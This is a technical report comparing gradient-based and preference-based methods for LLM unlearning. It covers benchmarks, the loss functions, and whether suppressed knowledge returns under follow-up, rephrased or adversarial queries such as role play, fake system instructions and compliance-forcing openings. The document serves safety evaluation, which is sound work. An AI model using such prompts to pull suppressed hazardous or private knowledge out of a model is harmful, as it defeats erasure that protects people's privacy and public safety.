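# Gradient-based and preference-based unlearning: which keeps erased information hidden under follow-up queries

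## What is unlearning, and what is a follow-up query?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a chosen part of its data, called the forget set. This report covers large language models, which predict the next word of a text and absorb many facts from the text they train on. The forget set might be one person's biography, a series of novels or laboratory know-how. The retain set is the data on which the model should still perform well.

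The straightforward way to get such a model is to discard the forget set and train again from scratch. The result, called the retrained reference, is the standard for judging other methods. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines unlearning as the search for a model whose output distribution $p_u$ is as close as possible to $p^*$, the distribution of the model retrained without the forget set. The unlearned model should therefore reveal as little as possible about the forget set and answer everything else as before. People often overlook that this definition does not make silence the goal. A retrained reference that was never trained on text about a novelist will still guess when a user asks about him, and will occasionally be right. A model that produces gibberish at the mention of his name therefore fails to match the reference, as does one that reveals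 the erased information.

In practice, hardly anyone can check against this standard. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They note that full retraining is generally infeasible for large models, partly because there is so much data and partly because outside auditors have no access to it. They set a simpler working goal, which is that the model should no longer memorize the forget set and should preserve all other content. They also distinguish requests to forget particular passages from requests to forget everything about a person, a book or a capability. The second kind is harder because facts about one entity are connected to facts about related entities.

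### Why anyone wants a model to forget

Privacy is the oldest motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather a chatbot not answer questions about them. Such requests arrive one after another. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask 31 days apart. The law allows 30 days for each request, so the developer has to unlearn twice in a row.

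Copyright is another reason for unlearning. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, and Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to comply with EU copyright law. Ren and colleagues infer from these laws that the need for unlearning is growing, but the laws set duties without specifying a technique for meeting them.

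The third motive is to remove hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a weak safeguard, because users find prompts that get around the refusal (jailbreaks). They reason that an unlearned model would be safer even after a jailbreak, because it would lack the dangerous knowledge.

This argument works only if the knowledge is gone. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods intended for removal, where the model no longer holds the information, from methods intended for suppression, where the model still holds it but its outputs don't show it. They suggest that data-protection law may demand removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the case Li and colleagues make, since suppression is likely to fail against a determined user in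 particular.

### Two families and a comparator

"Gradient-based" here means methods that raise the ordinary training loss (a measure of the model's error) on the data to be forgotten. The label is loose, because every method in this comparison computes gradients, the small corrections to a model's weights that lower some loss. Gradient ascent (GA) only raises the loss on this data, called the forget set, which makes the original answers less likely. Gradient difference (GradDiff, or GA+GD in some papers) does the same while training normally on the retain set.

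Preference-based methods derive from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For unlearning, the rejected answer states the fact to be forgotten, and the preferred one is often a refusal. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the rejected answer. SimNPO removes the copy of the original model that NPO uses for comparison, and AltPO adds a preferred answer that is a plausible alternative to the original.

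This report counts NPO as preference-based, but much of the literature groups it with gradient-based methods. Ren and colleagues classify it under gradient ascent. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts NPO and GradDiff in one family and DPO with refusals in another. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) treats GA and NPO as one kind of method, which works on the model's output probabilities. There is a case for this grouping, since NPO amounts to gradient ascent with a weight that shrinks as the answer fades. Comparing the two families therefore largely means comparing closely related methods. The names can also mislead. Maini and colleagues call one of their baselines Preference Optimization, but it is not DPO. They tried DPO, found it unstable, and instead used ordinary training to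 teach the model to give answers such as "I do not know the answer".

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) belongs to neither family and serves as the comparator. Li and colleagues developed it alongside their benchmark (an early version of their paper has a forerunner called CUT). A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU picks a middle layer and trains the model so that forget-set text produces useless activations there. Fan and colleagues write its loss as

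$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_f}\left[\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations on a forget-set text $x$, $\mathbf{u}$ for a random vector and $c$ for a number that sets its size. A further term holds the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. No particular answer appears in the loss, which is why RMU makes a useful contrast. If GA and NPO both leak under some follow-up query and RMU doesn't, the fault may lie in working on output probabilities and not in unlearning as such.

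### What the benchmarks contain

Most of the evidence comes from four public benchmarks. They differ in where the model learned the facts, which determines whether a retrained reference model can exist.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Where it learned this | Retrained reference | Beyond a single clean question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Fictitious authors | Fine-tuning for the test | Yes | No |
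| MUSE | News articles, Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning for the test | Yes | Text to continue, but no conversation |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Original training | No | No |
| RWKU | Famous people | Original training | No | Adversarial prompts, one at a time |

TOFU is the most controlled of them, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, from fixed attributes such as birthplace, genre, awards and the parents' professions. A profile in the same style, invented here as an example, could describe Benedikt Oyarzun, who was born in Punta Arenas in 1958, writes maritime crime novels and is the son of a ferry mechanic and a botanist. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget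 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs). The retrained reference, which Maini and colleagues call the retain model, takes little compute because it needs only the same fine-tuning with those authors left out.

One of TOFU's raw measures is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. It is crude because a wrong answer can score high. If the true answer is "Benedikt Oyarzun's father worked as a ferry mechanic" and the model writes "Benedikt Oyarzun's father worked as a clockmaker", six of the eight words match and the score is 0.75. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it had seen any of the benchmark's data and 0.98 after fine-tuning, so a model that never learned the facts can still score well above zero.

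The truth ratio is a better measure. It is the average length-adjusted probability the model gives to five false answers, written in the style of the true one, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true answer. If the model gives the true profession, ferry mechanic, a probability of 0.20 and the false professions an average of 0.02, the ratio is 0.1, so the true answer is ten times as probable as the average false one. A ratio near 1 means that the true and false answers are about equally probable.

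Forget quality, TOFU's headline score, compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model over the whole forget set with those of the retrained reference. The score is the p-value from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A high score is good because it means the test found no significant difference between the two models, with 0.05 as the customary threshold. Scores on the smallest forget set call for some caution, since a test on 40 questions can miss a difference that it would detect on 400.

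Model utility, the companion score, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers. These are the probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, on real authors and on general facts about the world. One very low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

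WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues counted 4,157 questions in the early version of their paper, while *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gives 3,668. The benchmark is called a proxy because experts wrote questions that are close to dangerous knowledge but don't contain it. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. Good unlearning lowers accuracy to about that level without changing the score on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam. The benchmark also includes papers and documents that serve as the forget set. Encyclopedia text (Wikitext) often serves as the retain set, as it still does in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

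A score of 25% can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, that it always picks the same letter, or that it is too damaged to read the question. Because the knowledge came from the original training data, nobody has a model retrained without it that could show which explanation is right. Fan and colleagues raise a related problem, which is that accuracy on fixed options doesn't show what the model writes when it has to answer in its own words.

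MUSE (Lee and colleagues) covers BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. It has six criteria, and the first three concern the person who wants the data removed. To test verbatim memory, MUSE gives the model the opening of a passage and uses ROUGE to measure how closely the model's continuation matches the original. To test knowledge memory, it asks the model questions about the text. The privacy score, PrivLeak, uses a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a text was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. PrivLeak compares how well this attack works on the unlearned model and on the retrained reference. Zero is ideal, a large negative value means too little unlearning, and a large positive value means too much, because predicting a text unusually badly also reveals that the model was altered.

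The other three criteria reflect the developer's concerns: performance on the retain set, behaviour as the forget set grows, and behaviour over successive removals. Lee and colleagues call the last one sustainability, and it concerns repeated requests to delete information, not repeated questions in a conversation.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous people as its targets. It supplies only the target's name and the original model, with no forget or retain corpus, because Jin and colleagues argue that in real life no one can find every training document that taught a model about, say, Stephen King. Text that the model itself writes about the person can serve as the forget set. Jin and colleagues chose famous people because many models already know about them without special preparation. Maini and colleagues question this choice because it is unclear what forgetting would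 mean for someone who appears all over the training data, and because public figures have less need of it. TOFU has a retrained model as a reference but tests facts learned in a few quick rounds of fine-tuning, while RWKU tests realistic facts but has no such reference.

RWKU goes furthest beyond plainly worded questions. Of its 13,131 forget probes, 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 are direct questions and 6,984, more than half, are adversarial prompts of nine kinds. These include role play, openings that push the model to comply, and reversed questions, which give the fact and ask for the person. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring facts that the model should retain. Both RWKU and *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) treat a lower ROUGE-L score on the forget probes as better unlearning and a higher score on the neighbour probes as less collateral damage. However,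 each probe is separate, so the model never receives a follow-up to its answer.

OpenUnlearning is a software framework that combines nine methods, 16 measures and three of the four benchmarks (all but RWKU). TOFU tests models on the same questions used in training, so Dorna and colleagues added reworded versions. Unlike TOFU's truth ratio, theirs has the true answer in the numerator, so a high value means the model still retains the information. Their stress tests are further training on the forgotten data, compression of the weights to 4 bits (quantization) and inspection of internal activations. They also include one jailbreak, which opens the reply with "Sure, here is the answer:", but no conversational tests.

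The framework's most useful part may be its test of the measures. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models that had seen the forget set and 30 that had not, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. ROUGE reached 0.79 and the truth ratio 0.95. They also scored unlearned models for how much they had forgotten, with higher scores meaning less knowledge left. The target is the score of the retrained reference, which was 0.31. GradDiff scored 0.97, well above that target.

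### The kinds of follow-up query

Almost all these scores come from single-turn evaluation, in which the experimenter asks each question once, in a fresh conversation. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* that existing benchmarks mostly use clean, non-adversarial queries, and Pan and Wang observe that people don't use chatbots this way. Users push back, ask again and bring up information. A chatbot processes the whole conversation before each reply, so its answer to a second message also depends on the first question and its own first answer.

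A follow-up query is any later message in which the user corrects, doubts, repeats, rephrases or adds context to a question about the forgotten information. Recovery occurs when the model again gives an answer that single-turn evaluation had counted as gone. Suppose a model has unlearned information about Benedikt Oyarzun, a user asks what his father did for a living, and the model replies that he was a schoolteacher. The user can then follow up in several ways.

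- Correction: the user tells the model that "schoolteacher" is wrong and asks for the right profession. In a stricter version the experimenter also bars the model from giving its first answer again.
- Request for a second look: the user doesn't call the answer wrong and only asks whether the model is sure.
- Earlier conversation: the question about the father comes at the end of a longer exchange, which may have been about Oyarzun's novels, about other writers or about something as remote as sociology.
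- Facts supplied by the user: the user mentions that Oyarzun grew up beside the harbour in Punta Arenas and that his mother was a botanist, and then asks about the father.
- Repetition: the user sends the same question ten times. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so an answer that is merely unlikely may turn up once.
- Rephrasing: the user asks how the elder Oyarzun earned his money, or puts the question in Spanish.
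- A question split into steps: the user asks where the family lived, then who the large employers in that town were, then which of them the father worked for.

Pan and Wang tested the first three. Rephrasing and repetition are borderline cases, because experimenters often send the reworded or repeated question as the first message of a new conversation. Strictly speaking, that isn't a follow-up, but it raises the same concern that the training changed the model's response to one wording and little else.

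A correct answer after a follow-up does not by itself show that the model has recovered hidden knowledge. If the user has already mentioned that the father repaired ferries, the model can repeat that from the conversation. If the question was whether Oyarzun was born in Chile or Argentina, a model told that its first answer was wrong can get the right one by switching to the other country. The clean control is to give the same follow-ups to a reference model retrained without the erased data and measure how often it answers correctly. Where no such model exists, as with WMDP, the experimenter has to calculate the chance level under the exact rules of the second question, which may be well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

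Some hard prompts are attacks rather than follow-up queries in this sense. Gupta and colleagues, for example, use a second language model to write and refine attacks, including some with assumed personas and fake system instructions. A user who asks "are you sure?" is not attacking the model. If that question reveals Oyarzun's data, a developer who promised to erase it can hardly blame an attack.

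## How do gradient-based methods suppress an answer?

Gradient ascent (GA) runs the model's ordinary training procedure in reverse. In ordinary training the model reads a question and predicts the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token predicted with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one predicted with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Maini and colleagues average this over the whole answer:

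$$\ell(x,w)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}-\log p_w(a_i\mid q,\,a_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token, $a_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $w$ stands for the model's weights. Training normally moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. GA averages the loss over the forget set $S_F$ and moves each weight the other way:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\nabla_w L(S_F,w_t)$$

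The step size $\eta$ is usually small, and one pass over TOFU's largest forget set takes about a dozen such updates.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the usual rationale for gradient ascent in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The model learned the forget set by lowering its loss on that data, so raising the loss should roughly undo the learning. But according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a language model's final weights depend on the path training took. Gradient ascent from those weights does not necessarily retrace that path, and nothing makes it stop at the weights the model would have had without the forget set.

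### Why ascent does not stop by itself

The last layer of a language model gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If $y$ is the correct token and $p$ its probability, the loss is $-\log p = -z_y+\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y}=p-1,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v}=p_v\quad(v\neq y).$$

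Ascent therefore pushes the correct token's logit down with strength $1-p$ and every other logit up with strength $p_v$. The downward push is only 0.1 at $p=0.9$, but it grows to 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 0.99 at $p=0.01$, when the model has almost stopped giving the answer. Ordinary training applies the same push with the opposite sign, so it settles as the model gets the answer right and the push fades. Ascent lowers $p$, so its push gets stronger as it continues.

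Suppose a model's vocabulary has two words, "ferry" with probability 0.90 and "clock" with probability 0.10, and each update acts directly on the logits with a step size of 1. Five updates lower the probability of "ferry" to 0.64, and five more lower it to 0.001. Each further update widens the gap between the two logits by almost 2, without limit, even though the model would already hardly ever output "ferry".

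*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu et al., 2026) states the same result formally: plain GA has no stationary point, meaning no set of weights at which the updates would stop. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) instead writes the gradient as $\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$ and attributes the problem to the factor $1/p$, which grows without limit as the answer's probability $p$ approaches zero. The two accounts agree once the softmax is included. The slope of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, so the $p$ cancels and leaves a push of $1-p$ on the logit, which stays bounded but doesn't shrink as the answer becomes less likely.

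In a real network, the updates change weights that also help produce everything else the model writes. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, prove for simple feedforward networks that if the loss goes to infinity under ascent, the logits do too. Then either the final layer's weights grow without bound or its gradients do at some of the steps, and the growth can spread to earlier layers. For a logistic classifier whose forget examples overlap very little, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of updates. Neither proof covers a full language model, but both concern the same loss and predict the failure that experimenters see, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. The model becomes useless for everything, including text unrelated to the forget set.

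The loss also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. A softmax can't set a token's probability to zero and can only shift it to other tokens, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that ascent can reach its goal by lowering the correct token's logit or by raising the others. By the derivatives above, the wrong token that was already most likely gains the most, whether or not it makes sense. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this a probability seesaw. In that paper, a GA-trained model asked for a fictitious person's email address wrote the word "at" 128 times.

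The easiest remedy is to stop early. According to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), gradient ascent often works on small forget sets, and practitioners typically limit it to a few passes over the data. But they have to choose when to stop, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the right moment comes.

### Two restraints: retained data and the original model

Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set $S_R$:

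$$L_{\text{diff}}=-L(S_F,w)+L(S_R,w)$$

Because of the minus sign, training performs gradient ascent on the first term. Maini and colleagues draw one random retained example for each forget example to limit computation. When they remove 10 authors, there are 200 pairs to forget and 3,800 to retain, so five passes over the forget set can cover at most 1,000 of the retained pairs.

The second term protects the answers it trains on and, to some degree, whatever resembles them. When Maini and colleagues ran GradDiff on Llama-2-7B, the model's ROUGE score on the other fictitious authors dropped sharply as it forgot the 10 authors. Its score dropped less on real authors and hardly moved on general facts. The damage was worst on the data closest to the forget set, even though the retain term was training on samples of that data. They also saw GradDiff zigzag, with utility collapsing as forgetting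 improved, then slowly returning as forget quality declined.

This happens because the forget and retain terms act on some of the same wording. Yin and colleagues counted the pairs of adjacent words in the questions and answers about TOFU's 20 forgotten authors and found that 44% also appear in the retained material. Training on "her father worked as a baker" reinforces some of the same weights that produce "his father worked as a ferry mechanic". The two terms can balance, but the forget term's push doesn't shrink, so there is no guarantee of where they will balance.

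To measure how far GradDiff suppresses an answer, Yin and colleagues took the most uncertain position in each answer and compared the probability of the correct token with that of the most probable alternative. In a GradDiff model with 1 billion parameters, the correct token was on average about a tenth as probable as the alternative. In the retrained reference model, which never learned the answer, it was about a fiftieth as probable, so GradDiff had suppressed the answer too little to match the reference. At 8 billion parameters, GradDiff pushed the answer below the reference level, but the model's general ability collapsed, with ROUGE scores of 0.09 or less on real authors and world facts.

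The other common restraint compares the new model with the original one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are identical. Maini and colleagues add its average over the retained texts to the ascent term:

$$L_{\text{KL}}=\operatorname{avg}_{s,i}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\,\Vert\,P_w(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\big)\;-\;L(S_F,w)$$

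Here $P_0$ and $P_w$ are the original and the new model's distributions over the next token after the first part of a retained text $s$. The average runs over the positions $i$ in each text and then over the texts. GradDiff rewards only the correct next word. The KL term covers the whole distribution, so it also preserves the probabilities the original model gave to other words, including its errors. It needs a copy of the original model during training. It starts at exactly zero because the two models are identical at first, and it constrains the new model only after that model has drifted from the original.

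Wang and colleagues recommend KL over GradDiff's retain term because it had a stronger protective effect in their measurements. But they used NPO as the forgetting loss, and the advantage doesn't carry over reliably to gradient ascent (GA). Xu and colleagues tried both restraints with GA on Llama-2-7B-chat, and the model was close to useless with either one. On TOFU with 20 forgotten authors, ROUGE-L on the retain set fell from 0.96 to 0.25 with the retain term and to 0.00 with KL. KL did better on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of invented private data, where the score fell from 0.99 to 0.10 with the retain term and to 0.24 with KL.

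The problem persists with a newer model. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports results for GA with a KL penalty on Llama-3.1-8B. Utility stayed between 36% and 54% on all three TOFU forget sets, but the forgetting score (higher is better) fell from 75% on the smallest set to 0% and 2% on the larger two.

Both restraints use only retained text, so neither keeps the model's answers about a forgotten author, such as Benedikt Oyarzun, readable. After two passes of training with the KL penalty, Maini and colleagues asked a Llama-2-7B model about a forgotten author's next career steps, and the reply trailed off into "running running running".

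### Making the push fade

If the trouble is a push that doesn't fade, the obvious repair is to make it fade. Wang and colleagues arrive at this through what they call the gradient effect, or G-effect. It is the dot product of two gradients, one of the unlearning objective and one of the model's loss on some chosen data:

$$e^{(t)}=\nabla_w \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D};w^{(t)})^{\top}\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_u(\mathcal{D}_u;w^{(t)})$$

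$\mathcal{L}_u$ is the objective that training minimizes on the forget data $\mathcal{D}_u$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on data $\mathcal{D}$. A negative value means that the next small update will make the model worse on $\mathcal{D}$, so good unlearning needs clearly negative values on the forget set and values of zero or above on everything else.

Wang and colleagues computed this for GA on Llama-2-7B with TOFU's middle forget set, over about 60 updates. The value fell to around −350,000 on the forget set and followed almost the same course on the other data, so every gain in forgetting came with comparable damage elsewhere. Most of the harm occurred between updates 20 and 40, and the layers nearest the input were damaged most. The values then returned towards zero only because further updates could do little more damage.

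Their repair, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), multiplies each token's term by the token's own probability raised to a power $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\sum_{i}p(s^i\mid s^{<i})^{\alpha}\,\log p(s^i\mid s^{<i})$$

If training treats the weight as constant during each update, the gradient with respect to the correct logit becomes $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha=5$ for the two smaller forget sets and $\alpha=7$ for the largest.

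| Probability of the correct token | Push under GA | Push under WGA, α = 1 | Push under WGA, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 0.0000000001 |

WGA amounts to automatic early stopping for each token separately. Wang and colleagues compared it with plain GA on Llama-2-7B, adding a KL penalty to both. The model's utility was 0.63 before unlearning. With plain GA, it fell to 0.54 after forgetting 2 authors and to 0 after forgetting 10 or 20. With WGA, it was 0.65, 0.64 and 0.62 after forgetting 2, 10 and 20 authors, respectively. A measure of how much of the forgotten text the model still stored fell from about 0.8 to below 0.1 in all three cases.

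That is a large improvement, but on the two larger forget sets, WGA's forget quality on Llama-2-7B was still far below 0.05, so the test easily distinguished the model from the retrained reference. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' goal, which was to remove as much knowledge as possible rather than to match the reference.

Later work supports using a fading loss but also suggests a drawback. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), WGA did better on TOFU than plain GA, even though only GA was given the true labels for which tokens in each answer carried the information to be forgotten. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares two ways of weighting tokens. Giving less weight to tokens the model already finds unlikely preserved the rest of the model better, while giving more weight to the tokens that carry the fact removed the information more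 completely. These aims conflict because the tokens that carry the fact tend to be the unlikely ones. "Mechanic" is harder to predict than "worked as a", so a fading loss weakens first on the word that states the fact.

Other bounded variants also keep the model from diverging. *BLADE* (2026) replaces gradient ascent with a loss that raises entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, and falls to zero once entropy reaches a set fraction of its maximum. Garg and colleagues keep GradDiff's loss but freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices (adapters). They pass these matrices through a bounded function such as the sine, so no added weight can exceed a fixed size. They report better forgetting and better retention than earlier adapter methods on TOFU and MUSE.

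### Mixing in safe answers

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, change the direction of the push instead of its size. For each forget example they collect $K-1$ "normal" texts, which are either similar in meaning but harmless or plainly safe, such as "I don't know". In their smoothed gradient ascent (SGA), a smoothing rate $r$ sets the weights:

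$$\Big(-\big(1-\tfrac{K-1}{K}r\big),\;-\tfrac{r}{K},\;\dots,\;-\tfrac{r}{K}\Big)$$

The first weight applies to the forget example and the rest to the normal texts. A negative weight means gradient ascent and a positive one means ordinary training. With $r=0$ this is plain GA. With two normal texts and $r=-3$, the forget example gets −3 and each normal text gets +1, so the model learns something else to say while it unlearns the original answer. A positive $r$ would make it unlearn the normal texts too. The loss that Pang and colleagues then derive appears to give $r$ the opposite sign, but their best results mostly came with negative values, which fits the weights above.

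SGA's gains over GA are less consistent than the paper claims. Pang and colleagues tested both on TOFU's smallest forget set. At the best setting on OPT-2.7B, forget quality rose from 0.05 to 0.40 with utility almost unchanged. On Phi-1.5B it rose from 0.05 to 0.10. On Llama-2-7B no setting improved on GA's 0.0068, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The normal texts for TOFU were mostly the retained question-answer pairs most similar to each forget example. This makes SGA close to GradDiff with a better-chosen retain set, which may account for much of its gain.

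### The missing second message

Every forgetting term above rests on the same quantity, $p(a_i\mid q,a_{<i})$, the probability of the next piece of the answer after one question and the earlier part of that answer. In a conversation the input also holds the model's first reply, $r_1$, and the user's follow-up, $f$, so the quantity that matters is

$$p(a_i\mid q,\,r_1,\,f,\,a_{<i}).$$

No term in GA, GradDiff, the KL objective, WGA or SGA contains $r_1$ or $f$. Training never includes the model's own wrong reply either, because $a_{<i}$ always comes from the true answer. Suppression can still carry over from the single question to the longer input, since the same weights process both, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does. On TOFU, the restraints likewise cover single questions about retained authors, so they don't measure whether the model's second reply still makes sense.

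This limit is more severe when the updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely. Suppose WGA has lowered the probability of "ferry mechanic" to 0.01 after the bare question about Oyarzun's father. The updates for those words have then nearly stopped, even if they would still have a probability of 0.3 after the user objects to the first answer. Plain GA would continue the updates and might well suppress the words after the objection too, but by then it might also have left the model unable to answer anything.

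## How do preference-based methods suppress an answer, and what do they gain?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from the training of chatbots, where people compare two responses to the same prompt and the model learns to favour the one they preferred. For unlearning, the developer writes the pairs and nobody has to compare anything. The question $x$ comes from the forget set, the rejected answer $y_l$ is the true one, and the preferred answer $y_w$ is a refusal such as "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues write the loss as

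$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model in training gives the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. Papers call this copy the reference model, but unlike the retrained reference, it still contains all the information in the forget set. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the positive number $\beta$ controls how fast the updates fade.

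Let $m$ be the change in the refusal's log-probability since the start of training minus the change in the true answer's. Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta m}}\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big).$$

Each update pushes the refusal up and the true answer down with the same weight, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap $m$ grows, regardless of which answer moved. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for DPO on TOFU, and the refusal's log-probability has risen by 45 while the true answer's has fallen by 5. Then $m$ is 50, the weight is 0.007, and training on this pair has almost stopped. If the true answer is ten tokens long, each token is on average still about 60% as likely as before. DPO can therefore produce a model that refuses readily but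 has forgotten little.

Some evidence from ordinary chatbot training is consistent with this. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues measured the two halves of DPO's gradient separately on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. On new prompts of the kind used in training, the preferred half drew the model towards the answers it eventually gave, while the rejected half had no clear effect on them. On related prompts from a different dataset, the rejected half had the larger effect late in training. None of the data was unlearning data, so the result is only suggestive for refusals.

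### NPO: keeping only the rejected answer

Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred answer from DPO. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is now simply the answer to forget. This loss can't go below zero, whereas the loss for gradient ascent (GA) has no lower limit. Its gradient is

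$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],\qquad W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

The term after $W$ is GA's gradient, so for any one answer, NPO's gradient points in the same direction as GA's and differs only in size.

At the start the two models are identical, so $W=1$ and NPO is the same as GA. With $\beta=0.1$, $W$ falls to about 0.89 once the answer is ten times less likely than it was, since $10^{-0.1}$ is about 0.79 and 2 × 0.79 / 1.79 is about 0.89. Once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 50, $W$ is about 0.013, since $e^{-5}$ is about 0.0067. The table also gives $W$ for a smaller and a larger $\beta$.

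| Change in the answer's probability | W at β = 0.01 | W at β = 0.1 | W at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times less likely | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Log-probability down by 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| Log-probability down by 50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | about 0.00000000003 |

A fall of 50 in log-probability is the total for the whole answer. Spread evenly over 40 tokens, it is 1.25 per token, which leaves each token 29% as likely as before. A token that had a probability of 0.95 would still have 0.27. The fall can also be uneven. All tokens in an answer share one weight, so if the model has only stopped opening its reply with "Benedikt Oyarzun's father", the weight can shrink before "ferry mechanic" has become much less likely. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), the fading version of GA, avoids this by giving each token its own weight.

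The column for $\beta=0.01$ shows where NPO is heading as $\beta$ shrinks. Write $r$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For small $\beta$, $r^\beta$ is close to $1+\beta\log r$, and so

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\approx\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+\log r.$$

The first term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. The second term, $\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, has the same gradient as GA. Zhang and colleagues prove the limit exactly. The two families therefore form a continuum with GA at one end, and a developer sets $\beta$ to choose a position on it.

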